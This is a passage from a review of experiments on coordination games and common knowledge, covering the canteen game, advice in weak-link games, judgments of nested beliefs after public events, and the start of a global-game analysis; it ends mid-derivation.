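The model could fit better if some participants chose at random. If 60% of them tossed a coin and the rest followed matched p-belief, the shares would be 40%, 50%, 50% and 70%, which is very close to the data. The original experiment would need a different mixture. The 85% in its common condition implies that 30% chose at random, which would put the private condition at 32.5% unless δ were also lowered almost to zero. With one free parameter for random choice and another for the prior, the model can fit either experiment well, but it did not predict the second from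 the first.

### Choices that ignore the payoffs

Thomas and colleagues also varied what the merchants could earn, which made little difference in the two-player experiments. Krafft and colleagues treat the choices as invariant to payoffs, so they model only one payoff condition. Bolander and colleagues describe the result as contrary to standard rational choice theory, which expects people to maximise their payoffs. This description is broadly right, but how strongly the result counts against the theory depends on which payoffs changed and by how much.

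In any model built on expected utility, changing the payoffs moves the threshold p*, and the share of people taking the risk changes only if somebody's probability of success, q, lies between the old threshold and the new one. The rational p-belief rule therefore also predicts that many payoff changes will leave choices the same. Its computed values of q are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it predicts the same choices for every threshold from one half up to just under 1. Only when p* falls below one half should the two middle conditions switch from nobody taking the risk to everybody taking it. Unchanged choices would therefore be consistent with the rule if an experiment moved the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, but moving it from 0.6 to 0.4 would be a severe test.

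Expected utility has trouble explaining a share of one half that does not change with p*. For the middle shares to stay put while p* moves, about half of the participants must have a q above the highest threshold and the other half a q below the lowest. At the payoffs that Krafft and colleagues used, half of the bakers would have to be more than 91% sure that the butcher will work with them, even though the other participants' choices suggest that he may well work alone. A softmax choice rule does not help much, because a softmax player takes the risk half of the time only when the two actions have the same expected payoff, which happens when q equals p*. For the share to stay at one half, beliefs about the butcher would have to move with the threshold, which depends on the price of dinner rolls.

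Beliefs could be split in that way if participants understood the story differently. Some may take "he forgot to mention it" to mean that the butcher will certainly play safe, and others may assume that he will work it out. Krafft and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that matched p-belief may be approximating such a mix. In that case, 50% is the proportion of confident people in a group, and no individual chooses at random. Mixed beliefs and individual randomness could produce the same shares, so distinguishing them would require the same people to choose repeatedly, with new partners and no feedback, to see whether they stay with one answer or switch.

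Matched p-belief is consistent with the invariance because it does not depend on the payoffs. Sampling can explain why the payoffs don't matter, but only if the baker imagines a single day. Her better action then depends only on whether the butcher makes hot dogs that day, for any payoffs with a > c > b. Payoffs do affect a baker who imagines two days and gives the butcher even odds of making hot dogs on each. At a threshold of 0.91, she needs him to make hot dogs on both days, so she takes the risk 25% of the time. At a threshold of 0.4, one day is enough, so she takes it 75% of the time. If the invariance is real and sampling explains it, people must be drawing very few samples.

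A rule that leaves out the payoffs cannot hold for all payoffs. Someone who could earn a fortune from hot dogs and almost nothing from dinner rolls would surely make hot dogs even if there were only a slim chance that their partner would too. In ordinary stag hunts, where the world state is known, more people choose stag as the threshold falls. The invariance that Thomas and colleagues found must therefore break down at some range of stakes, but their experiments did not locate it. This matters for anyone who uses the model to predict people's choices at payoffs the experiments did not cover, as Krafft and colleagues do when they simulate a computer partner for the butcher and baker game.

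## The canteen game, where shared knowledge never becomes common

Participants in the butcher and baker experiment read a description of who knew what. Bolander and colleagues wanted to see what people do when they have to work this out for themselves. They adapted an old riddle, in which two people hold consecutive numbers and each sees only their own, into a story about coffee.

### Why no arrival time is early enough

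Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, at times from 8:00 to 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time, so someone who arrives at 8:40 knows the other arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. Without talking, each goes to the canteen or to their office. The best outcome is to meet in the canteen, but they have time for that only if both arrive before 9:00. The next best is for both to go to their offices. The worst is for them to go to different places, or for either to go to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

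A player who arrives at 8:50 cannot be sure that both players are in time for coffee. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are, but also knows that the colleague may not know it. A player who arrives at 8:30 knows that the colleague knows it too. Each ten minutes earlier adds a level, so a player who arrives at 8:10 knows that the fact is shared knowledge to depth four, but it never becomes common knowledge, however early they arrive.

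A player who wants to be certain of not ending up alone can reason as follows.

1. At 9:00 or later there is no time for coffee, so everyone goes to the office.
2. At 8:50, the colleague may have arrived at 9:00 and gone to the office, so the canteen is not safe.
3. At 8:40, the colleague may have arrived at 8:50, followed step 2 and gone to the office, so the canteen is not safe then either.
4. The same holds at 8:30, and so on back to the earliest bus.

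Agreeing on a latest time for coffee would not help, because wherever the two set it, one will sometimes arrive just before it and the other just after. The only plan that never separates them is for both to go to the office every day.

### What a mistake costs

After choosing a place, players rated how certain they were that their colleague had chosen the same one. Online players started with $10 and lost some of it every round. If e is the stated probability of a match, meeting in the canteen cost −ln(e) dollars, matching in the offices cost twice that, and a mismatch cost −2 ln(1 − e) dollars.

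| Rating (stated probability) | Both in canteen | Both in offices | Different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain (0.5) | $0.69 | $1.39 | $1.39 |
| Slightly certain (0.625) | $0.47 | $0.94 | $1.96 |
| Somewhat certain (0.75) | $0.29 | $0.58 | $2.77 |
| Quite certain (0.875) | $0.13 | $0.27 | $4.16 |
| Very certain (0.99) | $0.01 | $0.02 | $9.21 |

If both players always go to the office and always say that they are very certain, each keeps $9.80 after ten rounds. Bolander and colleagues compare this with going to the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00. That plan fails when one player arrives at 8:50 and the other at 9:00, which they count as one pair of arrival times in six. A very certain player who plays a single round then expects to keep

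10 − 9.21 × 1/6 − 0.01 × 5/6 = $8.46,

against $9.98 under the office plan. (They count from 8:10. Counting from 8:00, the earliest time in the players' instructions, raises the first figure to about $8.70.)

The office plan guarantees this sum only if both players follow it. A general who stays put in the electronic mail game earns the same whatever the other general does, but a player who goes to the office incurs the full penalty if the colleague is in the canteen. Step 2 of the argument is therefore weaker than it looks. Suppose a player arrives at 8:50 and expects anyone who arrived at 8:40 to go to the canteen. Her colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:40 or 9:00, so the player has an even chance of being alone wherever she goes. The canteen is the better choice because players lose less when they match there than when they match in the offices.

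If she always says she is very certain, the canteen is better by only half a cent. But she can also say she is very uncertain. The office then costs her $1.39 whatever happens, and the canteen costs either $0.69 or $1.39. If she picks the best rating for each place, the canteen is worth choosing whenever her chance of company there is above about 28%.

Going to the canteen at any time before 9:00 is therefore also an equilibrium. With well-chosen ratings, it costs each player about 41 cents a round. The office plan would cost each of them only 2 cents, but neither player can bring it about alone.

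### What the players did

In the main experiment, 680 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, played up to ten rounds with the same partner throughout. They received a $2 fee and kept whatever remained of the $10. Two classes of artificial intelligence students at the Technical University of Denmark, one of 80 and one of 42, played up to 30 rounds with an imaginary $30.

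| Sample | Average rounds played | Players who lost everything | Share of starting sum kept | Average penalty per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 online players | 6.3 of 10 | 53% | 24% | $1.59 |
| 80 students | 27 of 30 | 18% | 27% | $0.83 |
| 42 students | 24.1 of 30 | 31% | 24% | $0.98 |

The online players kept an average of $2.36, about a quarter of what they would have kept under the office plan. Because a game ended as soon as either player ran out of money, only 46 of the 340 online pairs finished all ten rounds with money left.

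Very few players followed either of the two plans. Most used something like a cut-off strategy, but with no sharp cut-off. About 90% went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, about half did so at 8:50, and the great majority went to the office from 9:00 on. The two choices were equally common at around 8:50 in all three samples. Pairs met in the canteen more than 86% of the time when both arrived before 8:50, but almost half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 ended up in different places.

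The certainty ratings followed a similar pattern. Players who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were highly confident that they would have company in the canteen, while those who arrived at 8:50 were much less confident. Confidence fell most steeply in the larger class of students, whose course covered multi-agent systems.

Players hardly changed their behaviour over the rounds. The share going to the canteen stayed around 90% at 8:40 and around 50% at 8:50. After a mismatch, players gave lower ratings near the critical times, but the students' choices did not change significantly. The online players went to the canteen slightly less often. This did not help them, because their later mismatches happened at earlier arrival times. The later rounds are weaker evidence about online players than the early ones, because the pairs with the costliest mistakes had already dropped out.

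### Two models of the cut-off

Bolander and colleagues did not fit either model from the butcher and baker experiment to their game, and the calculations below are not theirs.

Matched p-belief sets the probability of a risky choice equal to the strongest common p-belief, in this case the belief that both players arrived before 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:50 gives this event a probability of ½, and a player who arrives earlier gives it a probability of 1. Whenever the event occurs, both players therefore give it a probability of at least ½, so it is ½-evident and there is common ½-belief in it.

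The value cannot be higher than 0.5. For any p above one half, a player at 8:50 does not p-believe that both are in time, so we must remove every pair that includes an 8:50 arrival. A player at 8:40 then assigns the remaining pairs a probability of only one half, so we must also remove the pairs that include 8:40. Repeating this step eventually removes every pair. The value is therefore 0.5 at every arrival time before 9:00, and matching predicts that half of the players go to the canteen at each of these times. This prediction is correct at 8:50, but it is 40 percentage points too low at 8:40 and at least as far off at earlier times.

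The rational p-belief rule, which did badly with the butchers and bakers, does better here. Even for a player who always claims to be very certain, the risk threshold is slightly below the common p-belief of one half, so the rule predicts that everyone who arrives before 9:00 goes to the canteen. This prediction is badly wrong only for 8:50 arrivals. Over the six arrival times before 9:00, the rule's mean squared error is at most about 0.05, compared with at least 0.13 for matching.

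Level-k reasoning can produce a cut-off before 9:00 if players treat the office as the safe choice and go to the canteen only when they are more likely than not to have company there. A level-0 player considers only their own arrival time and goes to the canteen if it is before 9:00. A level-1 player who arrives at 8:50 has only an even chance of company in the canteen, so they go to the office. A level-2 player goes to the office even at 8:40, because a level-1 colleague may have arrived at 8:50. Each extra level moves the cut-off ten minutes earlier.

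On this account, the half of players who go to the canteen at 8:50 are at level 0. The 10% who go to the office at 8:40 are at level 2 or above, which leaves about 40% at level 1. If nobody goes beyond level 2, players take an average of 0.6 steps of reasoning. Someone who arrives at 8:10 would need five steps to choose the office.

That estimate assumes the office is a safe option, which it isn't. Under the actual payoffs, a level-1 player who arrives at 8:50 should still go to the canteen, because there is an even chance of meeting the other player and a match there carries a smaller penalty. The same holds at every higher level, so the cut-off stays at 9:00 however deeply people reason. Someone who goes to the canteen at 8:40 may be a shallow reasoner, or may have worked through the whole problem and found that the canteen is the better choice.

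Noisy choice can account for the gradual fall in canteen choices at later arrival times. Suppose that players know how often others go to the canteen at each time, always rate themselves somewhat certain, and choose by the softmax rule. At 8:50, the chance of company in the canteen is about 45%, half of the 90% who go there at 8:40, and the two places have almost equal expected payoffs. At 8:40, the chance is about 75%, and the canteen's expected payoff is about $1.30 higher. With λ set to about 1.7 to match the 90% at 8:40, the rule predicts that 46% go to the canteen at 8:50 and 98% at 8:30. This is a mild test because the prediction uses the players' own choices, but the model works without assuming a limit on anyone's depth of reasoning.

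### The curse of shared knowledge

Bolander and colleagues instead propose that people treat a fact as common knowledge once they share it to a modest depth, a tendency they call the curse of shared knowledge. On this view, players either cannot tell shared knowledge from common knowledge or assume that their partner cannot. The researchers call this a plausible but unproven conjecture.

Their best evidence comes from a question they asked players after the game: if you could have agreed with your colleague beforehand on a time at which it is safe to go to the canteen, what would it be? About three quarters gave a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. An agreement would have removed any doubt about the colleague's strategy, so these answers are hard to explain as guesses about how other people play. However, some players may have understood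 "safe" loosely, as meaning that both would be in time for coffee, which would make 8:40 a correct answer.

A second question gives weaker support. When players were asked whether it would be common knowledge at 8:10 that going to the canteen was safe, 89% said yes. The researchers had explained this as meaning that both players had arrived before 9:00, which someone who arrives at 8:10 can be certain of. They also accept that players may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

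The researchers also ran a version with cards, to check that a taste for coffee did not explain the results. Twelve students at a study-abroad programme in Scandinavia each held a number from 2 to 10, always one away from their partner's, and chose a white or a black stone. If both chose white and both numbers were below 9, they earned $2 each. If both chose black, they earned $1 each. The pair lost everything they had earned if their choices differed, or if either chose white when one of the numbers was 9 or 10. The students heard the rules read aloud together. They chose white more than 90% of the time with a 6, which corresponds to arriving at 8:30, and about 20% of the time with an 8, which corresponds to 8:50.

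In interviews, most of these students said a safe limit existed, usually around 6 or 7. One proposed that everyone play white up to 5 and black from 6 on, and another pointed out that a pair holding a 5 and a 6 would then lose. Some saw this problem but used a limit anyway. One explained that any rule "would just keep going backwards" until everyone played black, yet always played white with a 4 or 5, believing a partner would not think that many steps ahead. Another thought always playing black was dangerous because the partner would probably play white.

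These students were responding reasonably to the people around them. In the main game, a player who arrives at 8:30 and goes to the office alone will miss the colleague at least nine times in ten. This helps explain why the players did not learn the office plan, since anyone who tries it without the partner's agreement loses money immediately. Some students said they played more cautiously when they had more to lose, which is also sensible. For a player with M dollars saved, a white stone is worth playing in a given round if the chance that the partner also plays white, with both cards below 9, exceeds (1 + M)/(3 + 2M). This threshold rises from one third with nothing saved to almost one half with a large sum.

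The certainty ratings are harder to defend. A player who arrived at 8:40 and went to the canteen had about a 75% chance of company. Saying "slightly certain" would have cost 84 cents on average, and saying "very certain" $2.31. The scoring rule even favours understatement, because it doubles the penalty for a mismatch but not for a meeting in the canteen. A player with a chance q of company in the canteen does best to state a probability of q/(2 − q), so someone who is 90% sure should state 82%.

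If players had made roughly the same choices but picked the best confidence rating each time, they would have lost between 60 and 80 cents a round. The online players' average penalty was $1.59, so about half or more came from misplaced confidence. The curse of shared knowledge therefore explains the players' confidence better than it explains where they went.

### Advice that reaches players in different ways

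In the canteen game, players are unsure of a fact that sets the payoffs. Other experimenters have told everyone the payoffs and varied only what players know about a piece of advice. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had 90 students in Rome play a weak-link game, in which earnings depend on the lowest number chosen. In each of 13 rounds, a student met a new random partner and both chose a number from 1 to 7. Each earned 6 plus twice the lower number, minus their own number. Students earned 13 each if both chose 7 and 7 each if both chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when their partner chose 1 earned only 1.

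A player who raises their number by one step gains 1 if the partner's number is at least as high as the new one, and loses 1 otherwise. The step is therefore worth taking if the partner is more likely than not to choose at least that number, so the risk threshold is one half.

From the fourth round, three of the four groups received advice to choose 7.

| Condition | Players | How the advice reached them | Pairs in which both chose 7, rounds 4–13 |
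|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | No advice | 13.8% |
| Mutual knowledge | 30 | On each player's screen, with no mention of anyone else seeing it | 27.3% |
| Message exchange | 26 | On screen; players then sent it to their partner and received a confirmation | 52% |
| Common knowledge | 18 | The experimenter read it aloud | 28.8% |

The public announcement produced no more success than private advice, and the exchange of messages produced much more than either. Devetag and colleagues had expected success to rise with each level of knowledge. In the market, the reverse happened, and the loudspeaker worked better than any message.

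The experimenter read the announcement out only once, while the screens repeated the advice every round, which put the announcement at a disadvantage. Repetition can't explain the whole gap, since in the fourth round itself 80% of players chose 7 after exchanging messages and 60% after the announcement. But with groups of 26 and 18, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The tests that show highly significant differences overstate the evidence, because they pool ten rounds of choices by the same few dozen people, who kept meeting one another.

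Devetag and colleagues suggest that people who send a recommendation feel committed to following it, and expect the same of a partner who sends one to them. This would explain the contrast with the market, where the messenger only reported the price and nobody made a commitment.

Before the fourth round, each player predicted the average number that the others would choose. The mean forecast was 4.6 without advice, 5.5 with private advice, 5.9 after the announcement and 6.2 after the messages. Private advice could raise players' forecasts only if they assumed that the others had seen it too, or would make the same choice for some other reason. Devetag and colleagues favour the first explanation. If they are right, the players who received private advice assumed a level of knowledge that nobody had given them, much as Bolander and colleagues believe the canteen players did.

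In the earlier experiments that Devetag and colleagues review, public announcements helped to different degrees. In one study of large groups, players reached the best outcome only when they heard the advice read aloud. When they could all read the same advice, and knew that they all could, they reached the worst outcome. In another study, with groups of five whose members changed every round, neither written nor spoken advice was enough, and only a larger, publicly announced bonus worked. In a stag hunt, written advice was enough. Group size probably explains part of the difference. If each person independently chooses the highest number with probability 0.8, four partners all do so only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a single partner.

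### A game that some players do not fully see

People can also lack common knowledge of the game itself. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, showed 130 people at the University of Warwick a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector lies between the two black ones, which makes it unique. The computer could turn or flip the disc before each choice, so a player could not reliably find any other particular sector again. Two players who both aim for the unique sector always match, while two who both aim for a black one match half the time. But some people don't notice the unique sector, so they don't know the better option exists.

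Each participant did three tasks. In the first, they won £5 for picking the same sector twice. In the second, they predicted what another person had picked in the first task. In the third, they won £5 if they and a partner picked the same sector. In the third task, the unique sector wins with probability q, the chance that the partner picks it, and a black sector wins with probability (1 − q)/2 at best. A player who has noticed the unique sector should therefore choose it if q is at least one third.

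In the first task, 75 people (58%) picked the unique sector both times. Of these, 57 also chose it in the other two tasks. Seven chose black in both of those tasks, apparently because they thought other people had not noticed the unique sector. Another seven predicted that the other person would choose the unique sector but chose black themselves when they had to match a partner. Külpmann and Khantadze attribute this to higher-level doubt, because these players thought others had noticed the unique sector but were not sure others would think the same of them.

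The evidence for that last group of seven is thin. Two people did the opposite, predicting black and then choosing the unique sector, which no belief in the researchers' model can explain. If both patterns were simple mistakes and equally likely, a split of at least seven to two in this direction would occur about 9% of the time. The researchers report a far smaller p-value, but they compare the seven with players who choose at random among all 625 possible combinations of answers, which is an easy benchmark to beat.

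Külpmann and Khantadze conclude that assuming common knowledge, or a high enough common p-belief, is the best tractable approximation, although neither assumption allows for the 18% or so whose beliefs stopped them. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, applies the rules from the butcher and baker experiment to the third task. If players who notice the unique sector know that 58% of people notice it, two such players have common 0.58-belief that both have noticed it. This is above the threshold of one third, so the rational rule predicts that all of them choose the unique sector, while matching predicts that 58% do. The actual share was 80%, about equally far from both predictions.

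The researchers also treat the result as evidence against models, such as the electronic mail game, in which a small departure from common knowledge prevents coordination altogether. But the risk threshold here, one third, is too low for the generals' argument to apply. The unique sector would be worth choosing even for a player with fairly large doubts about their partner.

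## How people judge nested beliefs after public and private events

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred people's beliefs about each other from their choices. De Freitas and colleagues asked about beliefs directly. They described an event that two characters know about and had people judge how far the characters' knowledge of each other's knowledge goes.

The researchers had reason not to infer nested beliefs from people's choices, because a public event might directly trigger the urge to coordinate, much as the full moon leads corals to release their eggs and sperm together.

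### Public events as a mental shortcut

De Freitas and colleagues propose that people combine an ability to work through a few levels of who knows what with an intuitive sense that some events are public. Once people see that an event is public, they can accept a belief of any depth about it without working through the levels below. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), Pinker says that the best everyday equivalent of common knowledge is "It's out there".

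An event is public only if people can see that everyone can see it. Suppose the residents of an apartment building all peer through cracks in their drapes at an obvious act of vandalism in the courtyard. The vandalism is not public, because although they all know about it, none of them knows that the others do.

De Freitas and colleagues express common knowledge with a statement that refers to itself. Let n be the statement "Ed and Sally know x, and Ed and Sally know n". It is short enough to hold in mind, but it implies that they know x, that they know that they know x, and so on without limit. A p-evident event has the same self-referring form. De Freitas and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "common knowledge" loosely enough to include common p-belief.

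### The stories, the videos and the questions

In Study 1, 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each read three short stories about Edward and Sally. The stories were about a car crash outside a garden, a confrontation on a train, and Sally's complaint to her boss about Edward's ringtone. Each person read one story with asymmetrical information, one with reciprocal information, and one with public information.

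In Study 2, 57 people watched four cartoons in which Edward and Sally are library guards and a student spills coffee. The researchers used videos because people might struggle with long sentences about beliefs rather than with the beliefs themselves.

| Information | What happens | Deepest rated thought that Edward has grounds for |
|---|---|---|
| Private (Study 2) | Both guards see the spill from different aisles. Neither sees the other. | The event itself |
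| Asymmetrical (Study 1) | Edward sees the crash. Sally's roommate phones Sally about it and mentions that Edward saw it. | The event itself |
| Reciprocal (Study 1) | The roommate then tells Edward about the phone call. | Two embeddings |
| Reciprocal (Study 2) | Each guard peers through the shelves and sees the other looking at the spill. Neither notices being seen. | The event itself |
| Doubly reciprocal (Study 2) | Security footage later shows each guard that the other saw them looking. | Two embeddings |
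| Public (both studies) | Edward and Sally see the event together, in plain view of each other. | Any depth |

After each story or video, participants rated on a slider from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was having each of four thoughts. In the garden story, the thought with no embeddings was "A car crash just happened", and the thought with two was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash." The thought with four began with the same sentence and added that Sally understands that Edward realises that she knows it. The thought with six repeated this pattern once more.

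Nobody can follow a thought with eighteen embeddings, so the researchers asked about one indirectly. Participants read an eighteen-level statement about what Edward and Sally know, then chose between three commentators, who all found it hard to think about. The first said that Edward and Sally have this knowledge no matter how many more clauses are added, the second said that they do not, and the third said that there was no way to tell.

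### Confidence hardly falls with depth after a public event

After public events in Study 1, participants were on average 87.7% certain that Edward was thinking of the event itself. Their certainty fell to 76.2% for two embeddings, then only slightly further, to 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. If people had built up the deeper thoughts round by round, losing the same proportion of their confidence each time as in the first drop, their certainty would have fallen to about 66% at four embeddings and 58% at six.

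Participants gave the embedded thoughts much lower ratings after asymmetrical information. They also rated the thoughts with four and six embeddings lower after reciprocal information than after public events, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

The answers about the commentators followed a similar pattern. In Study 1, 63.3% sided with the first commentator after a public event, compared with 23.3% after an asymmetrical one. In Study 2, 89.5% did so after a public event and 17.5% after a private one.

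De Freitas and colleagues compared the ratings with those of an ideal observer, who attributes to Edward exactly the thoughts that he has grounds for. They fitted the twelve average ratings of Study 1 with three predictors: the ideal observer's pattern, a steady decline with depth, and differences in the rate of decline between conditions. Together these explained 90.5% of the variance. The ideal observer's pattern uniquely explained 37.4%, the steady decline 4.9%, and the differences in decline 0.6%. The remaining 48% or so is shared among the predictors. The thought about the event itself is both the shallowest and the only one that Edward has grounds for in every condition, so a high rating for it fits the ideal observer's pattern and the steady decline equally well.

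The three predictors explained 74.4% of the variance in the sixteen averages of Study 2, and the ideal observer's pattern alone accounted for 39.3%. The predictors explained much less of the variance in individual participants' judgments, about 30% in each study.

The ideal observer is too strict a standard in one respect. The sliders asked what Edward *is thinking*, and a participant could see that he has grounds for a thought with six embeddings but still doubt that he had it during a car crash. Some of the fall from 87.7% to 72.5% may therefore reflect reasonable doubt.

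### Recursion collapse and recursion extrapolation

De Freitas and colleagues name two errors that make people's judgments depart from the ideal pattern. In recursion collapse, a person loses track of the levels and treats a deeply nested belief as a simpler one. In recursion extrapolation, a person treats knowledge that is private, or shared only to a limited depth, as common knowledge.

De Freitas and Pinker made the second error themselves while designing Study 2, when they assumed that asymmetrical information gives grounds for two levels of embedded belief. Huang spotted the mistake, but the study had no question about a single level, which would have distinguished private from reciprocal information.

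The participants' ratings also suggest extrapolation. After private events, their certainty in the embedded thoughts was between 30.2% and 35.5%, although Edward had no grounds for any of them. Some participants may just have avoided the end of the slider. The question about the commentators had no slider, but participants could have answered it at random. In Study 2, only 10.5% failed to side with the first commentator after a public event. If people who answered at random chose evenly among the three commentators, they made up at most 16% of the sample and contributed at most 5 of the 17.5 percentage points after a private event. Unless people guessed more often about private events, most of that 17.5% extrapolated.

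The evidence for collapse is weaker. De Freitas and colleagues infer it because people's confidence declines with depth, which they attribute to mental effort. But in Study 2 the steady decline explained only 0.07% of the variance across participants, which was not statistically significant. People could also become less confident without losing track.

### How many levels people can track

O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, showed 66 Edinburgh students filmed stories with up to seven levels of belief. After each story, they asked the students which of two short scenes was consistent with it. One pair of scenes differed only in whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows how Bernard feels. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time and did no worse at the seventh level than at the first, although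 they felt less sure as the levels increased.

Other researchers doubt that people can follow so many levels. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, point out that people can often answer such questions correctly after following only part of the chain. They took a nine-level question from earlier research and shortened it in all sixteen possible ways by cutting levels from one end or the other. Fourteen of the shortened questions had the same answer as the full one. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions in two earlier studies, one of them by O'Grady and colleagues.

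They then wrote stories in which most of the shortened questions have different answers from the full one. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house and garden while five members of the family come and go, each with a different idea of where it is. Participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. On five-level questions, 80% of answers were correct for the older kind, compared with 17% for the new kind and 15% for the new kind in a second study. Guessing among the seven possible answers would give 14%. With a £10 bonus, encouragement to use pen and paper, and easier questions leading up to the hard one, 45% of answers were correct.

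These stories probably underestimate what people can do in simpler settings. Many children of five or six pass simple second-level tasks, but even adults made mistakes on the second-level questions here, and Wilson and colleagues blame the number of characters and places. Still, the older tasks do not always produce high scores. Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, gave one of them to 110 adolescents and young adults, who understood the third to fifth levels less well than the first two. Apperly (2025), in *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, also calls the evidence for high levels weak. (Apperly is one of Wilson's co-authors.)

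Wilson and colleagues count Edward's own thinking as a level, so his thought with six embeddings is a seventh-level belief. Participants who were 72.5% certain of it are unlikely to have worked through all seven levels. Either a shortcut or following only part of the chain would explain their confidence. After a public event, Edward has grounds for every shortened version of the thought, so a participant who read only the first sentence would give it a high rating.

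The reciprocal stories of Study 1 help separate these explanations, because there Edward has grounds for the first sentence but not for the rest. If participants had read only that sentence, they would have rated the deeper thoughts as highly as after a public event. Instead, they rated them lower and sided with the first commentator much less often, so many must have noticed that the event was not public. However, they rated the embedded thoughts higher after reciprocal than after asymmetrical information, and either error could explain this. Someone who forgets the later sentences, which is a collapse, would give the same rating as someone who extrapolates.

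### Whether public events really justify beliefs of every depth

The ideal observer infers common knowledge from a public event. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that this inference is wrong, using the example of people looking at a sailboat. Suppose the mast looks three metres tall to one of them. For all she knows, it looks very slightly shorter to her companion. If it did, then for all he knew, it would look slightly shorter still to her. Repeating this step enough times leads to a mast that looks less than a metre tall. They therefore lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than a metre, though anyone would call that fact public.

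Kajii and Morris discuss a similar problem for common p-belief. Two people each see a number on a circle of length 1, and each thinks the other's number is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.01 of their own. The claim they are judging is that both numbers lie outside a stretch of the circle 0.1 long. At p = 0.8, each further level of belief fails for people about 0.006 further from the stretch than the level before, and by the 83rd level it fails for everyone. A person on the far side of the circle is therefore right to accept six levels but wrong to accept all of them. If the same is true of car crashes, the participants who sided with the first commentator were also extrapolating.

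Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, offer a way to keep the intuition that such facts are public. The philosopher David Lewis based common knowledge on a situation that gives everyone reason to believe both that the situation holds and that the fact in question is true. Bozdag and Roy use this idea to explain what makes an event public, and argue that it can apply where the endless chain of knowledge fails. Their account also fits the question about the commentators, which De Freitas and colleagues designed to find out what Edward has *reason* to believe. *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality* (2023) goes further and rejects the idea that people need nested beliefs for something to be out in the open between them.

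### What the errors imply for models of coordination

Recursion collapse counts against models in which players work through many levels of belief before they act. These include iterated matching with a large k and, if read as an account of how people think, the argument that generals who exchange confirmations won't attack. It counts less against level-k models with a small k, which require only a few levels of reasoning. It isn't a problem for the p-belief rules when a loudspeaker announces the price, because a baker can recognise the announcement as public without working through the levels. It is more of a problem when a messenger brings the price, because the rules' predictions then depend on exactly what he told each merchant.

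Recursion extrapolation counts against the p-belief rules more directly. Under both rules, a player's weakest level of belief limits how willing they are to take the risk, but a player who extrapolates ignores that limit. Extrapolation also counts against the equilibrium analysis of the electronic mail game, in which one missing level prevents an attack. It is easier to reconcile with level-k reasoning, since a level-k player needs only a few levels and would act the same way if the rest were missing. But a level-k player has no view about the deeper levels, while the participants who sided with the first commentator did have one. Their answers are closer to the curse of shared knowledge, which Bolander and colleagues proposed to explain overconfidence in the canteen game.

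Extrapolation could also explain why some merchants took the risk with private knowledge. In the original experiment, 15% did so, which is close to the 17.5% who accepted arbitrarily deep knowledge after a private event. The match may be a coincidence, since 39% took the risk in the replication.

The high ratings after public events fit the idea that people store "it is public" as a single belief, much as a player might recognise a p-evident event. Krafft and colleagues ask whether people track how strong a common p-belief is or only whether it is strong enough. These ratings don't settle whether the belief is graded, because every public event in the studies was unmistakably public. If Sally had been wearing headphones when Edward's phone rang, people's confidence at every depth should fall to roughly the chance that she heard it if the belief is graded, but stay high until they stop regarding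 the event as public if it is all-or-nothing.

The participants were also judging other people's beliefs, with nothing to gain or lose. They could see everything that both characters saw, whereas a player has to guess what a partner has noticed. Researchers could have the same people rate a partner's beliefs and then play the market game with that partner. If the people who extrapolate also make hot dogs after a private message, their beliefs about beliefs probably influence their choices. If the ratings do not predict the choices, people may be responding directly to the loudspeaker, without reasoning about what their partner believes.

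## Investing on a noisy private signal of the payoff

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, collected both choices and beliefs from the same players. In their game, each player has a private, slightly wrong estimate of what success will pay. Economists call this a global game, a type Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. The theory predicts that if the errors in the estimates are small enough, the game has only one equilibrium, even if it would have many with no errors.

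### How small errors leave one equilibrium

Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing costs T = 18 tokens, and staying out costs and earns nothing. A successful investment returns θ tokens, where θ is the world state. If θ is between 0 and 100, the investment succeeds only if both players invest. At 100 or above, it succeeds even if only one player invests, and below 0 it always fails. The computer draws θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

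Suppose first that both players see θ exactly. The safe payoff is 0, failure pays −T and success pays θ − T, so the risk threshold is p* = T/θ. With T = 18, p* is 0.9 when θ is 20, 0.5 when θ is 36 and 0.225 when θ is 80. For any θ between 18 and 100, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is to invest whenever θ is above 18, and the risk-dominant one is to invest only when θ is above 36, where p* is below one half.

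Now suppose each player sees only a private signal, x = θ + error. The two errors are independent and have the same small standard deviation, σ. The players can then rule out strategies by starting from both ends of the range of signals.

1. A player with a signal well above 100 invests whatever the partner does. A player with a signal below 18 stays out, because the investment would lose money even with a willing partner.
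2. Take a player whose signal is exactly 100 and who knows that the partner invests at any higher signal. Since both errors have the same distribution, the partner's signal is as likely to be above 100 as below it. Investing therefore pays at least 100/2 − 18 = 32 on average, so this player invests too, and so does one with a slightly lower signal.
3. The same step works from each new limit k as long as k/2 exceeds 18, so the limit falls to 36.
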